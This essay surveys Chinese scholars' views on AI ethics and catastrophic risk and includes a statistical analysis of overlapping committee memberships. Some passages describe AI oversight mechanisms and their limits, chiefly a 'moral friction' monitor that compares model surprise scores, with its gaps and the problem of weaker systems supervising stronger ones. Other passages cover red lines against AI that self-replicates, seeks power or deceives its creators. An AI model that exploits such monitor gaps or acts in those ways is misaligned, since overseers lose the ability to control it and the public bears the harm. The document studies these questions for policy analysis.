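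Governments and companies usually manage risk by identifying a hazard, estimating its probability and severity, and applying controls in proportion. Yang and colleagues think this works for ordinary AI because the hazard has clear boundaries and the people it threatens stay the same. They argue that the danger from ASI would grow gradually out of the relationship between person and machine, and that the relationship would change the person's judgement and desires, so nobody could reliably estimate the probability of harm.

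Their main example is an American man who took his own life after forming an emotional bond with Google's Gemini chatbot. His father sued Google. They borrow from the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk, who described human life as a set of shared spaces, from the "bubble" of two people who are close to the nation. They think the man and the chatbot formed a bubble in which only one side had emotional needs. It's a serious argument about chatbots, but it doesn't establish much about ASI, because Gemini is not superintelligent. The case looks more like evidence that present systems can do the kind of harm American ethicists worry about.

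Yang and colleagues would respond to ASI with what they call an intelligent contract between humans and machines, which both sides could revise. To show that engineers could build one, they describe a monitor for "moral friction". It works in three steps:

1. The AI in use and a reference model each process the same text. For every unit of text, the monitor works out how surprising each model finds it, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it.
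2. The monitor subtracts the reference model's surprise from that of the AI in use, and adds up the differences as the text goes on.
3. If the total passes a threshold that humans have set, the system stops and sends the case for review.

For example, if the AI in use gave a word a probability of 0.1 and the reference model gave it 0.4, that word would add about 1.4 to the total. A second program then marks any clash between rules as "both" true and false, so that the contradiction doesn't invalidate the rest of its reasoning. A small language model explains the clash in plain words to a committee of philosophers, lawyers, scientists and members of the public, who decide.

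The first step is weak because surprise is a doubtful measure of moral difficulty. A text may score as surprising because it is in an unusual dialect, while a politely worded request for help with fraud may not. Yang and colleagues also want the system to catch more than 90% of ethical conflicts, although they argue that such risks are hard to measure. And if a small model has to explain a superintelligence's conduct to the committee, a weaker system is again supervising a stronger one, as in the paradox Yang had found in superalignment.

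They also want every party to the contract, including the ASI, to have an equal vote on revisions. They reason that unequal votes would turn the contract into a command, which an ASI far stronger than humans would have no reason to obey. But an ASI that strong could also ignore a vote it had lost, so equal votes would help only if it already cared about keeping agreements.

In their report, Yang and colleagues are also more sympathetic to national goals than most American ethics researchers are. They write that the ultimate purpose of setting an ethical agenda is "to build a country strong in science and technology". They sort ethical issues by their effect on innovation, putting justice and the digital divide under "constraining innovation", and privacy and value alignment under problems that engineers can solve. An American ethicist would probably object more to that classification than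 to anything in the report about ASI.

### Lawyers with a different starting point

Zhang Linghan, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, belongs to neither group. She sat on the UN advisory body with Zeng and is the first-named drafter of a scholars' proposal for an *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*. Her UN seat is evidence that organisers looking for Chinese experts could choose a lawyer without a record in either ethics philosophy or technical safety. The proposal is a joint text, so it is not a reliable guide to her personal view of long-term risk.

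Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences who led a rival draft law, has been more explicit about catastrophe. In an essay summarised in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, he cited scientists' warnings that a misaligned superintelligence could threaten human survival. He wanted the State Council to have the power to suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk AI technologies, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. Most of the essay concerns ordinary legal matters, such as fragmented rules and unclear authority. He treats the risk of extinction as one more reason to pass a comprehensive law, and sees no need to choose between it and other dangers.

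### Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo

Three leading computer scientists have written or spoken about both the present and future dangers of AI, mostly in Chinese and often to audiences in China. Logogram's newsletter essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* collects their remarks and argues that, given the language and audiences, they are unlikely to be making these remarks mainly for foreigners. The essay also warns that prominent Chinese scholars generally avoid contradicting Party guidelines, though they have considerable freedom on matters where the leadership has not yet settled its view.

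Huang Tiejun is a Peking University professor who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. In 2015 he wrote that machines could match or surpass the human brain, and admitted he didn't know "whether we'll encounter angels or devils". In 2021 he and Gao Wen were two of the seven people who wrote the paper on the dangers of AGI that made Gao an early voice on catastrophic risk. Huang, Gao and their co-authors traced the danger to models people can't interpret, algorithms and hardware that fail, and an autonomous consciousness people can't control. They wanted developers to choose an AGI's motives carefully and give it human values.

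Logogram finds the paper muddled, with good reason. The paper calls for AGI to develop a human-like consciousness so that it can learn more efficiently, but elsewhere lists consciousness among the sources of danger. It also recommends using evolutionary algorithms to instil human values, then describes this as extremely difficult. The paper is evidence of early concern more than of a worked-out plan.

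In 2023 Huang signed the pause letter. In a mid-2025 interview he said the risks should be dealt with by speeding up defences rather than by holding back the technology. He has also called for investing as much in responding to risks as in development, though he doubts this will happen. Logogram notes that his academy has not been a major producer of safety research.

Huang belongs among the dual-role scholars. He sat on the ministry governance committee in 2019, has written about the dangers of AGI, and signed a call to pause. However, his membership is confirmed only for 2019, and the committee wrote ethical principles but was not a dedicated ethics body.

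Zhou Bowen qualifies for much the same reason, though his link to ethics is weaker. He now directs Shanghai AI Laboratory, which does some of the best Chinese work on testing models for dangerous capabilities. He says he has been thinking about AGI since 2016, but he began to talk publicly about safety much more recently. Counting him, at least four of the committee's seven original members, including Zeng and Xue, have worked on catastrophic risk. The ministry probably didn't pick Zhou Bowen because of catastrophic risk, since he was then an executive at an online retailer.

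His best-known idea, presented in 2024, is the "45-degree law". If one axis of a graph shows an AI's capability and the other its safety, progress should follow the diagonal, so that neither gets ahead. His laboratory and Concordia AI then published a framework that sets red lines and early-warning signs for cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication, and the laboratory tested 18 models against it. The law is hard to apply because nobody has a common unit for safety and capability. Logogram also points out that SafeWork-R1, the model that Zhou Bowen's team built to be safe by design, doesn't obviously differ in its training from other advanced language models.

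Zhang Bo, who helped found AI research at Tsinghua in 1978, applies the idea of loss of control to present systems as well. In 2022 he said that people had expected to lose control of robots only when the machines approached human intelligence, but had "already lost control" while they were still rudimentary. He meant neural networks that fail in ways nobody can predict or explain. He worried about algorithmic bias and deepfake fraud, and dismissed the use of AI to make weapons. He has also warned of "catastrophic consequences" if AI develops subjective consciousness. Zhang Bo traces all these worries to systems that people don't understand well enough to control, whereas American researchers would divide them between two fields. He has a commercial interest in this view as chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells AI security technology.

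Others who do not work mainly on either subject have raised similar concerns. At the 2025 World AI Conference, Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist who had briefed the Politburo that April, said that an AI in charge of its own training might "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". In China Daily's *Humans must keep control of artificial intelligence* (2026), the engineer Wu Hequan described large models as statistical systems without genuine perception, which shows that an expert can insist on human control without believing that superintelligence is near.

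### Why a state think tank ranked loss of control low

Some in the official safety network feel less urgency than the scientists. In November 2025 CAICT, the industry ministry's research academy and a member of CnAISDA, published a 58-page report on AI 安全, meaning both safety and security. Its four authors came from CAICT, an industry alliance, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security, according to ChinAI, political scientist Jeff Ding's translation newsletter.

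CAICT ranked risks by severity, likelihood, and the maturity of the technology behind them. According to Concordia AI, it gave high priority to severe risks that current systems already pose. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries were a medium priority because they are common but do limited harm. Loss of control of AGI was "medium-low" because, though extremely severe, it is unlikely in the near term and the technology is immature. CAICT still wanted long-term monitoring and technical preparation for it.

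The ranking is open to dispute because it depends on how likely each hazard is. Suppose one hazard has a 50% chance of doing 10 units of harm and another has a 1% chance of doing 10,000. The average harm is 5 units for the first and 100 for the second, so a planner using averages would put the second first. But if the true chance of the second were 0.01%, its average harm would be 1 unit and the order would reverse. Nobody can measure the probability of losing control of AGI that precisely, which gives CAICT a reason to spend money where it has evidence. Its critics can answer that safety research takes years, so the choice depends on whether there would be enough warning to do it, as with Xue's agile governance.

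CAICT's testing followed its priorities. CAICT examined 15 open-source coding models from three Chinese developers and rated two of them high-risk. In one set of tests, people without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. The report did not cover chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear misuse, although CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had publicly warned about it that July. CAICT's priorities may therefore reflect its authors' expertise in cybersecurity as much as a settled view of the whole field.

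The ranking may also be out of date, since Concordia AI reported in September 2026 that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the biological risks of AI.

### Disagreements and their targets

The table sets out the main disagreements. The last column records whether anybody criticised the other side by name.

| Question | Positions | Kind of disagreement | Named criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
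| How soon will AI match people at everything? | Huang (2024): in about 20 years. Zhou Bowen: AGI is imminent | Timing | No |
| How urgent is loss of control? | CAICT (2025): medium-low priority. Zhou Bowen (2024): safety must keep pace with capability | Priority | No |
| Should developers slow down? | Zeng (2025 and 2026): yes, and ban superintelligence until it is safe. Huang (2025): build defences faster | Substance | No |
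| Should an AI have a sense of self? | Zeng (2025): yes, as a basis for empathy. Zhang Bo: unnecessary, and consciousness could be catastrophic | Substance | No |
| Can ordinary risk management handle superintelligence? | Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory (2025): set thresholds and test. Yang and colleagues (2026): no | Substance | Yes, of Concordia AI |
| Is superintelligence a serious subject? | Yang (2026): yes. Unnamed scholars: new rhetoric or entertainment | Substance | No |
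| Is AI like nuclear technology? | Su and Jia (2025): a misleading comparison. Other scholars and policymakers: a useful model | Substance | No |
| What do shared warnings achieve? | Hinton (2025): AI may threaten human survival. Dong (2025): apparent agreement hides a paradox | Priority | Yes, of Hinton |

Some of these differences are smaller than they look. Huang forecasts machines that can do anything humans can, much faster, while Zhou Bowen may mean something less demanding by AGI. The dispute about a sense of self is probably the deepest, because Zeng would build into AI something close to what Zhang Bo fears and the 2021 paper warns against. Zhang Bo has speculated that aligning a model fully with humans would require self-awareness, but he thinks machine intelligence need not resemble the human kind. He and Zeng both worry about catastrophe but differ over how minds work.

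Writing from the ethics side, Yang and colleagues at Fudan argue that Concordia AI, a leading Chinese safety organisation, hasn't taken superintelligence seriously enough. They accept that its method is effective for conventional AI but claim that it "ceases to function" against AGI and ASI. American ethicists made the opposite criticism in 2023, when they accused safety researchers of taking imaginary machines too seriously. Yang and colleagues also cite work on AI safety as a global public good as part of the ethics of technology, which suggests that they regard safety as one of their own subjects.

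Yang has also argued with sceptics. In an early 2026 article, *超级智能与存在论难题的破解* ("Superintelligence and the resolution of ontological dilemmas"), he wrote that some scholars dismissed superintelligence as new rhetoric or a form of entertainment. He agreed with them that industry does real harm by using the media to sell a dream, but thought that dwelling on this would lead the discussion astray. Yang didn't identify these scholars, but some people in China evidently hold a view similar to that of the American ethicists.

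Writing from an international relations perspective, Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025), of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, argued that safety researchers' favourite comparison, between AI and nuclear technology, leads to two mistakes. It hides real differences in how the two technologies work and spread their effects, and it makes people think of a new Cold War in which only the United States and China matter. Their objection is relevant to the arms-control model that comes naturally to diplomats such as Fu Ying. Su and Jia do not deny the danger, and they still want global cooperation on AI 安全 (here mainly "safety").

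Dong Ting comes nearer to questioning the warnings themselves. Dong (2023), in *Fears over AI dangers*, argued that such fears were hindering the chance of a better future. Dong (2025), in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, described scientists and policymakers nodding gravely at Hinton's speech in Shanghai, and wrote that their apparent agreement "masks a profound paradox in AI governance". Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy put both articles on its website, even though Fu, who leads the centre, had signed the Shanghai Consensus alongside Hinton, so it evidently doesn't require its writers to share one view of extreme risk. Dong named a foreign scientist, just as Fu had disagreed openly with Bengio, and neither of them attacked a Chinese colleague.

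Wang Yanyu (2020), a historian of science at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, listed the failure of ethical constraints and of corporate self-regulation among the reasons existing governance would struggle to contain future AI. American safety researchers make a similar complaint, that ethical principles give engineers too little to act on. Wang proposed a new field of AI risk research but did not call ethicists' work a waste of time.

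The nearest Chinese equivalent to American ethicists' criticism of both the AI industry and those who predict catastrophe may be an article by the Fudan political economist Chen Yun (陈云) in *AI时代的数智治理* ("Digital and intelligent governance in the AI era"), revised in March 2026. Chen warns that the pursuit of efficiency can crowd out the question of which goals are worth pursuing, and lists technological feudalism among the article's keywords. Chen ends with a humanist manifesto that rejects both technological utopianism and stories of the end of the world. Mitchell and her co-authors made a similar complaint about concentrated power in 2023, but they aimed it at a particular letter and the people behind it.

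## What their documents say about both kinds of risk

Zeng Yi led the drafting of one set of Chinese AI ethics principles in 2019, and he and Xue Lan belonged to the ministry committee that issued two similar documents. Both men have also signed IDAIS statements about AI escaping human control. So have other committee members, including Huang Tiejun (Beijing, 2024) and Gao Qiqi (Shanghai, 2025), according to the signatory lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, the organisers' record of the first four meetings. If these scholars see bias and loss of control as parts of one problem, some of these documents should connect the two.

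### Three ethics documents, 2019 to 2021

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence led the release of the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* on 25 May 2019. Zeng was the lead drafter, and Tsinghua, Peking University and several research institutes endorsed the text the same day. Seven of its 15 principles concern research and development, three concern use and five concern governance.

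American ethics researchers would find most of the drafters' concerns familiar. They wanted developers to make systems as fair as possible, reduce discrimination, and respect privacy, dignity and autonomy. They wanted people to give informed consent, and to be able to withdraw their data or leave a service when something unexpected happened. They also favoured caution about applications that might have "huge impacts on human employment".

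Only the last principle, "Long-term Planning", names AGI and superintelligence. In it, the drafters encouraged continuous research on the potential risks and "strategic designs" to keep AI beneficial. The principle takes up 38 of roughly 630 words in the English version. Another principle, "Control Risks", deals with the reliability and security of AI systems in general. In a third, the drafters favoured international cooperation to avoid a "malicious AI race", which could concern either kind of risk. They did not explain why researchers concerned with either biased hiring or superintelligence should care about both.

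The ministry committee published its eight *Governance Principles* on 17 June. TechNode (2019), which cited Xue's summary of them, described the release as a response to rising privacy concerns in China. In New America's translation, the committee wanted developers to eliminate bias and discrimination at every stage from data collection to use, protect personal information and narrow the digital divide. It also wanted AI systems to become more controllable.

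The only sentence about more capable AI comes at the very end, under "agile governance", the approach Xue favours. In it the committee called for continued research on "potential future risks from increasingly advanced AI". The sentence makes up 26 of the roughly 490 words.

The committee did not use the terms AGI or superintelligence, though one of its members, Zeng, had led the drafting of a text three weeks earlier that contained both. The two documents end in almost the same way. Zeng's drafters wanted AI to "always be beneficial to society and nature", and the committee wanted it to move always "in a direction that is beneficial to society". The similarity suggests that the committee took the idea from the earlier text, without its most speculative terms. Other members or ministry officials may have objected to those terms, or perhaps nobody pressed for them.

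The committee's *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (September 2021) are longer, with 25 articles, and do not cover AGI or superintelligence, but they have the strongest wording on control. One of the six basic norms lets people refuse an AI service, withdraw from it at any time and suspend an AI system at any time, and requires AI to stay "always under meaningful human control". That clause makes up between 3% and 4% of the text. The quotation is from a translation on the website of Zeng's ethics centre, reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies.

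*Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has "always under human control" without the word "meaningful". That word sets a stricter test, because someone who can stop a system but can't follow what it is doing doesn't have meaningful control. Zeng described the same problem to the Security Council as cognitive overload. Since his centre published the version with "meaningful", the word may reflect his reading more than the committee's intention.

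This clause connects the two subjects more closely than anything else in the three documents. A patient who prefers a human doctor and an engineer who shuts down a malfunctioning system are both using the power to decide, and the committee covered both cases with one norm. But the committee probably had ordinary products in mind. In its accompanying note, which CSET also translated, it lists public concerns about privacy, bias, discrimination and fairness as considerations in the drafting, but does not mention loss of control.

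In one other article, the committee wanted managers to set up early warning of risks and improve their handling of "ethical risks". In another, it wanted suppliers to prepare for emergencies and systemic failures. Both articles could apply to a dangerous AI, but they apply equally to a faulty booking system. CSET also pointed out that the committee specified no penalties or means of enforcing the norms. The 2021 clause about control may not have been an early statement about runaway AI, though it is easy to read it that way because Xi later used nearly the same phrase.

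### What the IDAIS signatories asked for

The IDAIS statements are almost entirely about extreme risk. At the first meeting, near Oxford in October 2023, the signatories warned that uncontrolled development of frontier AI could pose "unacceptable risks to humanity". In Beijing the following March they proposed red lines that would ban the development of systems that could copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power or deceive their creators. The ban would also cover systems that help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. They compared the task to the Cold War cooperation between scientists and governments that helped to avert nuclear war.

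The Venice meeting of September 2024 focused more on institutions. The signatories wanted international agreements and authorities to prepare for AI emergencies, stronger safety guarantees from developers, and more funding for safety research, including ways to verify developers' and governments' claims. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* quotes their warning that loss of human control or malicious use "could lead to catastrophic outcomes for all of humanity".

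Noema's article takes its title from the main idea of the Venice statement. Xue and other policy advisers had joined Shanghai AI Laboratory in using the same phrase two months earlier. In economics, a public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that people can't easily be kept from using. A method for detecting deception in AI models fits this definition fairly well, since a second country can use it without taking anything from the first. Each government therefore has a reason to wait for another to pay, and safety research gets too little money unless they share the cost. The same reasoning would apply to a method for detecting racial bias in hiring software, so the idea could have connected the two subjects, but the organisers' summary of the Venice statement applies it only to the dangers of advanced AI.

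After the 2025 Shanghai statement, which was mainly about deception, the signatories turned to misuse. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports on the fifth and latest meeting. The signatories expect non-state groups with minimal technical skill to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and they think biological misuse will follow soon after. They also regard cybersecurity events as a warning about broader dangers, including loss of control. This is the clearest example in the series of using one risk to anticipate another, but all the risks are of the kind that safety researchers study.

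Bias, privacy and jobs do not come up in the organisers' or Tsinghua's accounts. The full statements may include a passing phrase about rights that the summaries omit, but none of the main demands concerns these subjects. This is weak evidence of what the signatories think about ethics, because the organisers set up IDAIS to deal with extreme risk, and Chinese and Western scientists would probably find it much harder to agree on a text about privacy or state surveillance. Xue chaired the committee that called for fair algorithms in 2021 and signed the Beijing red lines in 2024. The committee and the dialogue had different purposes, so he need not have changed his mind.

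### The World Internet Conference's 2025 report

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* discusses both kinds of risk at length. Zeng, Wang and colleagues published it through the World Internet Conference in December 2025. Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh led the work, which aimed to design a UN-centred system of AI governance.

The section on broad use and misuse covers biased data, opaque decisions, privacy, employment and the digital divide. Its examples include discrimination by automated recruitment and credit systems, with a note on an Amazon CV-screening program that turned out to be sexist. The next section covers AGI, "potential Superintelligence", autonomous weapons and threats to "even human survival". Each section fills about two of the report's 35 pages of main text, a much more even split than in the 2019 principles.

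Zeng and colleagues arrange the risks mainly by scale. Bias, fraud and manipulation harm people and weaken trust within a society, while the major risks could cross borders and disrupt energy, finance or nuclear security. They argue that a regulatory gap in one country could grow into a global danger, which they call the "barrel effect", presumably after the saying that a barrel holds only as much water as its shortest stave allows. This is the closest they come to arguing that ordinary failures of governance and catastrophic ones belong together.

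They would also have the UN handle the whole range of risks through one dialogue system. Experts would discuss routine risks, specialist organisations would handle risks in their own sectors, and national representatives or leaders would take up risks that might affect whole systems. Xue's approach is similar. Officials can manage bias and loss of control together this way, but that doesn't show that the two have a common cause.

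Zeng and colleagues' remedies for loss of control include principles of trustworthy AI with "technological, ethical, and managerial dimensions" and rules for AI in nuclear, biological, chemical and missile work. They thus treat ethics as one means of keeping control, as Xi did in his July 2026 speech, but they don't explain how it would work. Zeng had theorized elsewhere that an AI with empathy would consider human wellbeing without being ordered to, but the report doesn't mention this theory.

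Their recommendations are less balanced than their account of the risks. Of the 25 proposals in an appendix, one is for international dialogue about "AI runaway risks", and others would have countries monitor frontier models, manage computing power and other critical resources, and halt dangerous work in an emergency. None is specifically about bias, privacy or jobs. Nine concern the balance between development and governance, and most of these would give poorer countries money, technology or a say in decisions. As in Xue's writing, the proposals address fairness mainly between countries rather than between people.

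The 2025 report also covers military AI, which the same programme's 2026 report leaves out. Zeng and colleagues warned that losing control of autonomous weapons could lead to strategic miscalculation and even affect nuclear safety. Zeng co-led both reports, so his interests can't fully explain the difference. Other contributors or the conference's choice of theme may have strongly influenced which risks each edition included.

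### The clauses side by side

The table treats the five IDAIS statements as one series.

| Document | Lead authors | Ethics topics | Catastrophic topics | Link between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (May 2019) | Zeng Yi, lead drafter | Bias, privacy, consent, jobs, inclusion | AGI and superintelligence, in one of 15 principles | Lists both |
| Governance Principles (June 2019) | Ministry committee, chaired by Xue Lan | Bias, privacy, accountability, digital divide | Future risks from more advanced AI, in one sentence | Lists both |
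| Ethical Norms (September 2021) | Ministry committee | Bias, privacy, consent, vulnerable groups | Constant human control, power to suspend systems; no AGI | One clause covers users' choice and human control, without an argument |
| IDAIS statements (2023–2026) | Founders: Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio, Zhang Ya-Qin, Stuart Russell | None in the organisers' or Tsinghua's summaries | Loss of control, deception, self-replication, weapons, cyberattacks | No ethics topics to link |
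| World Internet Conference report (December 2025) | Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | Bias, privacy, jobs, discrimination | AGI, superintelligence, loss of control, human survival | Arranges both by scale; includes ethical principles among the remedies for loss of control |

The documents that cover both subjects mostly put them side by side without arguing that they belong together. In the United States, by contrast, Roytburg and Miller wrote a paper arguing that the two fields should unify. The Chinese authors may have found the connection obvious, or they may not have thought about it, since a list of principles doesn't have to explain why its items belong together.

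The choice of topics also seems to have depended more on the organization behind each document than on the person. Zeng contributed to every document in the table, but the share of each text about catastrophic risk ranges from under 4% in the *Ethical Norms*, even counting the clause on human control, to nearly all of the IDAIS statements. A scholar's signature on one of these texts is therefore a poor guide to how they would divide their own attention. It is better evidence that they did not see the two subjects as rivals, because someone who thought superintelligence was a fantasy would be unlikely to sign the Beijing red lines.

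### Drafting habits and shared belief

Official Chinese documents tend to include every approved concern, so a text that covers both bias and uncontrolled AI may reflect only how drafters work. Warnings about data and platform monopolies appear in all three ethics documents. All three, like the 2025 report, also mention a "community of common destiny" or a "shared future" for humanity, a standard Party slogan. The phrase about control has spread too, from the committee's norms in 2021 to Xi's speech of July 2026. A drafter can repeat such a phrase without holding a firm opinion about it.

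Documents from elsewhere also discuss both kinds of risk. The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries signed in November 2023, covers bias and privacy as well as catastrophic harm, yet American and British researchers were divided over the two subjects at the time and remained so afterwards. A text that has to satisfy many parties will probably cover most of their concerns, so a document that mentions both risks is very weak evidence that researchers in China aren't divided into camps.

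Drafting habits do not explain everything in these texts. In May 2019 there was no official formula about AGI or superintelligence for Zeng's drafters to repeat, and the ministry committee left both terms out the following month. Someone must have wanted them in the Beijing text, most likely Zeng, who was the lead drafter and had already joined the advisory board of the Cambridge project on AGI risks. The joint listing in this case probably does reflect a belief, though only one man's, and officials adopted his general idea sooner than his language.

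More recent official texts also go beyond familiar phrases. Concordia AI judged that the Global AI Governance Action Plan, which China released at the World AI Conference in July 2025, had detailed proposals on AI safety, though it was unclear how anyone would implement them. Such proposals take more thought than a slogan, and somebody in government must have requested or at least accepted them.

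The meaning of "control" may be the strongest evidence of a real connection between AI ethics and safety. DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of expert comments on Xi's speech, discusses an essay that the Party's main theory journal published the day before. The essay defined human control broadly enough to include preserving human judgement and power in an age of AI. By that definition, a person who lets an obedient machine make every decision has lost control, as has an engineer whose system won't shut down. Zeng similarly told the Sanders panel that handing over decisions is one way of losing control. Defined this way, control is a concern of both ethics and safety, because human autonomy is at stake in both.

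It also makes official statements about control harder to interpret. According to DigiChina, neither the speech nor other policy signals make it clear that China's leaders worry about misaligned AI in the sense that safety researchers do. Xi's distinction between "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险) may point to a growing worry about flaws in the models themselves, but a single phrase is weak evidence. In practice, a company could claim to satisfy the 2021 clause by adding a stop button and letting customers opt out, but to respect the Beijing red lines, it would have to make sure that its model could not copy itself, seek power or deceive its testers.

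## What shared membership can and cannot prove

Four of the seven people whom the science ministry put on its governance committee in 2019 have signed an IDAIS statement on extreme AI risk: Zeng Yi, Xue Lan, Huang Tiejun and Gao Qiqi. This overlap doesn't rule out separate ethics and safety camps among Chinese researchers. The two groups might share some members even if the ministry and the IDAIS organisers had chosen people at random, and they will probably share more because nobody chooses experts that way.

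### How much overlap chance would produce

Suppose that N people are eligible for two bodies. One body takes a of them at random, and the other takes b without looking at the first body's choice. Each member of the second body has a chance of a/N of also sitting on the first, so the two share ab/N members on average. The probability that they share exactly k members is

P(k) = C(a, k) × C(N − a, b − k) / C(N, b)

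where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r people from n. The numerator multiplies the ways of choosing k people from the first body by the ways of filling the remaining seats with everybody else. The denominator counts every possible second body.

If two committees of ten and eight members were drawn at random from 40 eligible people, they would share two members on average and three or more about 31% of the time, so three names in common would be unremarkable. If 400 people were eligible, the average would fall to 0.2, and the committees would share three or more members only about 0.06% of the time.

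Nobody knows how many Chinese scholars the appointing bodies would consider, so the table below uses pools of 40, 100 and 400. It covers the UN advisory body, with its two known Chinese members, Zeng and the lawyer Zhang Linghan, and the expert advisory panel of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which Yoshua Bengio chaired. Thirty governments nominated that panel's national members, and China nominated Zeng. The figure of 20 Chinese IDAIS signatories is an assumption.

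| Bodies compared | Sizes | Shared members | Expected, N = 40 | Expected, N = 100 | Expected, N = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry's 2017 strategic committee and 2019 governance committee | 27 and 7 | 1 (Xue) | 4.7 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| Governance committee and UN advisory body | 7 and 2 | 1 (Zeng) | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Governance committee and safety report panel | 7 and 1 | 1 (Zeng) | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
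| Governance committee and UN scientific panel | 7 and 2 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Governance committee and IDAIS signatories | 7 and 20 (assumed) | At least 4 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 0.35 |

If the ministry had drawn its 2017 and 2019 committees at random from the same 40 people, the chance of their sharing at most one member would have been about 0.3%. One shared member is the average for a pool of 189, since 27 × 7 / 189 = 1. Four, the number of IDAIS signatories, is the average for a pool of only 35, since 7 × 20 / 35 = 4.

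Ecologists use the same arithmetic to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking a catch, releasing it, and counting the marked fish in the next catch. The two Chinese estimates differ by a factor of more than five, and both are rough, because one depends on a single shared member and the other on an assumed 20 signatories. The method also assumes that everyone in the pool is equally likely to be picked. But the ministry evidently wanted senior engineers in 2017, while the 2019 committee and IDAIS both needed people interested in governance, so there is probably no single pool to estimate.

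Zeng's seats are harder to attribute to chance. If 40 people were eligible, the governance committee and the UN advisory body would share at least one member 32% of the time, so an overlap between those two is unsurprising. The chance that China's only member of the safety report panel would also sit on both is 7/N × 2/N, where N is the number of people eligible. That is about 0.9% for a pool of 40 and roughly one in 11,000 for a pool of 400. These figures make the overlap look more surprising than it is, because the three bodies come from a list that began with Zeng's own posts. The odds of anyone's record will also look very small if that person was picked for having the most appointments.

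### Why appointments are not random draws

A UN office or a dialogue organiser needs somebody who can argue a case in English. A ministry tends to prefer people it already knows, and the Chinese government is unlikely to nominate a scholar it distrusts for an international panel. The baseline can allow for such preferences by giving each eligible person a different chance of a seat. If person i has a chance p of joining one body and a chance q of joining the other, and the two bodies choose separately, then

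expected overlap = sum of (p × q) over all N people = ab/N + N × Cov(p, q)

Cov(p, q) is the covariance, which is positive when people likely to get a seat on one body also tend to be likely to get one on the other. Overlap above the random baseline therefore measures how far the two bodies favour the same people, not what those people, or the researchers who were passed over, think about each other's work.

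In the invented example of committees of ten and eight with 400 people eligible, 20 of the 400 might be senior, speak good English and have official contacts. If both committees fill 60% of their seats from those 20, each of the 20 has a 30% chance of a seat on the larger committee and a 24% chance of a seat on the smaller one. The expected overlap is then about 1.5 people, more than seven times the 0.2 expected if members were chosen at random.

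Suppose the 400 were split into two hostile camps of 200, ethicists and safety researchers, with ten of the favoured people in each. If the appointing bodies ignored the split, each person's chances would stay the same, and the expected overlap would still be 1.5, as it would be with no camps. It would fall to zero only if one committee took just ethicists and the other just safety researchers. Shared membership in China can therefore only rule out that ministries and dialogue organisers reserve the two kinds of body for separate groups. Researchers could still be divided if the appointing bodies ignored the division.

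Each seat can also help its holder win the next. Suppose 40 people enter a lottery with one ticket each, and every seat won adds five tickets. The winner of the first seat then holds 6 of the 45 tickets for the second, a 13% chance compared with 2.5% in a fair draw. If the same person wins again, they hold 11 of the 50 tickets for the third. The chance that the first winner takes both of the next two seats is about 2.9%, roughly 47 times the chance in a fair draw, even though all 40 people are equally qualified.

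There is some evidence that this happens when international organisations use science. Asatani, Iwata and colleagues (2025), in *Influential scientists shape knowledge flows between science and IGO policy*, traced 230,737 papers that intergovernmental organisations had cited in policy documents between 2015 and 2023. Of all papers published since 2015, 0.71% had received such a citation directly, compared with more than 10% of papers with a co-author who already had at least eight policy-cited papers. Papers from China, Japan and South Korea received fewer policy citations than expected from their number, but most of the gap closed once Asatani and colleagues allowed for authors' earlier policy citations. An organisation that knows few Chinese experts may rely even more on the few it does know.

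The researchers also matched climate papers by influential scientists with papers on very similar subjects by others. Policy documents cited 50.1% of the influential scientists' papers and 28.1% of the rest. Some of this gap arises because the researchers identified influential scientists by counting policy citations. Policy influence was less concentrated among a few authors in data science and AI, where 3.5% of policy-cited authors accounted for 30% of the policy-cited papers, than in climate modelling, where 0.62% did. The study measured citations rather than appointments, so it is only indirect evidence about committee seats.

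Chinese organisations can recur across reports, as people do. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) share at least ten contributing organisations, including the industry ministry's research academy, People.cn and a centre at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. The overlap may reflect convenience, since a host that already has a working group has little reason to recruit a new one the next year.

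### One person on many bodies, and many people on one

Zeng's posts document one person's career. His tenth seat adds a little to what is known about him and the people who appoint him, but almost nothing to what is known about a lecturer in Wuhan who studies algorithmic bias. Ten people with one seat each would be better evidence on whether ordinary researchers are divided.

Co-authorship can mislead in the same way. *Super Co-alignment*, by Zeng and colleagues, has 16 authors, and 15 of them, including Zeng, list at least one institute or laboratory connected with him. The affiliations also include Peking University and Beijing Normal University, which can make the paper's support look broader than it is. The paper is good evidence that ethics and safety mix within his group, but weak evidence about other groups.

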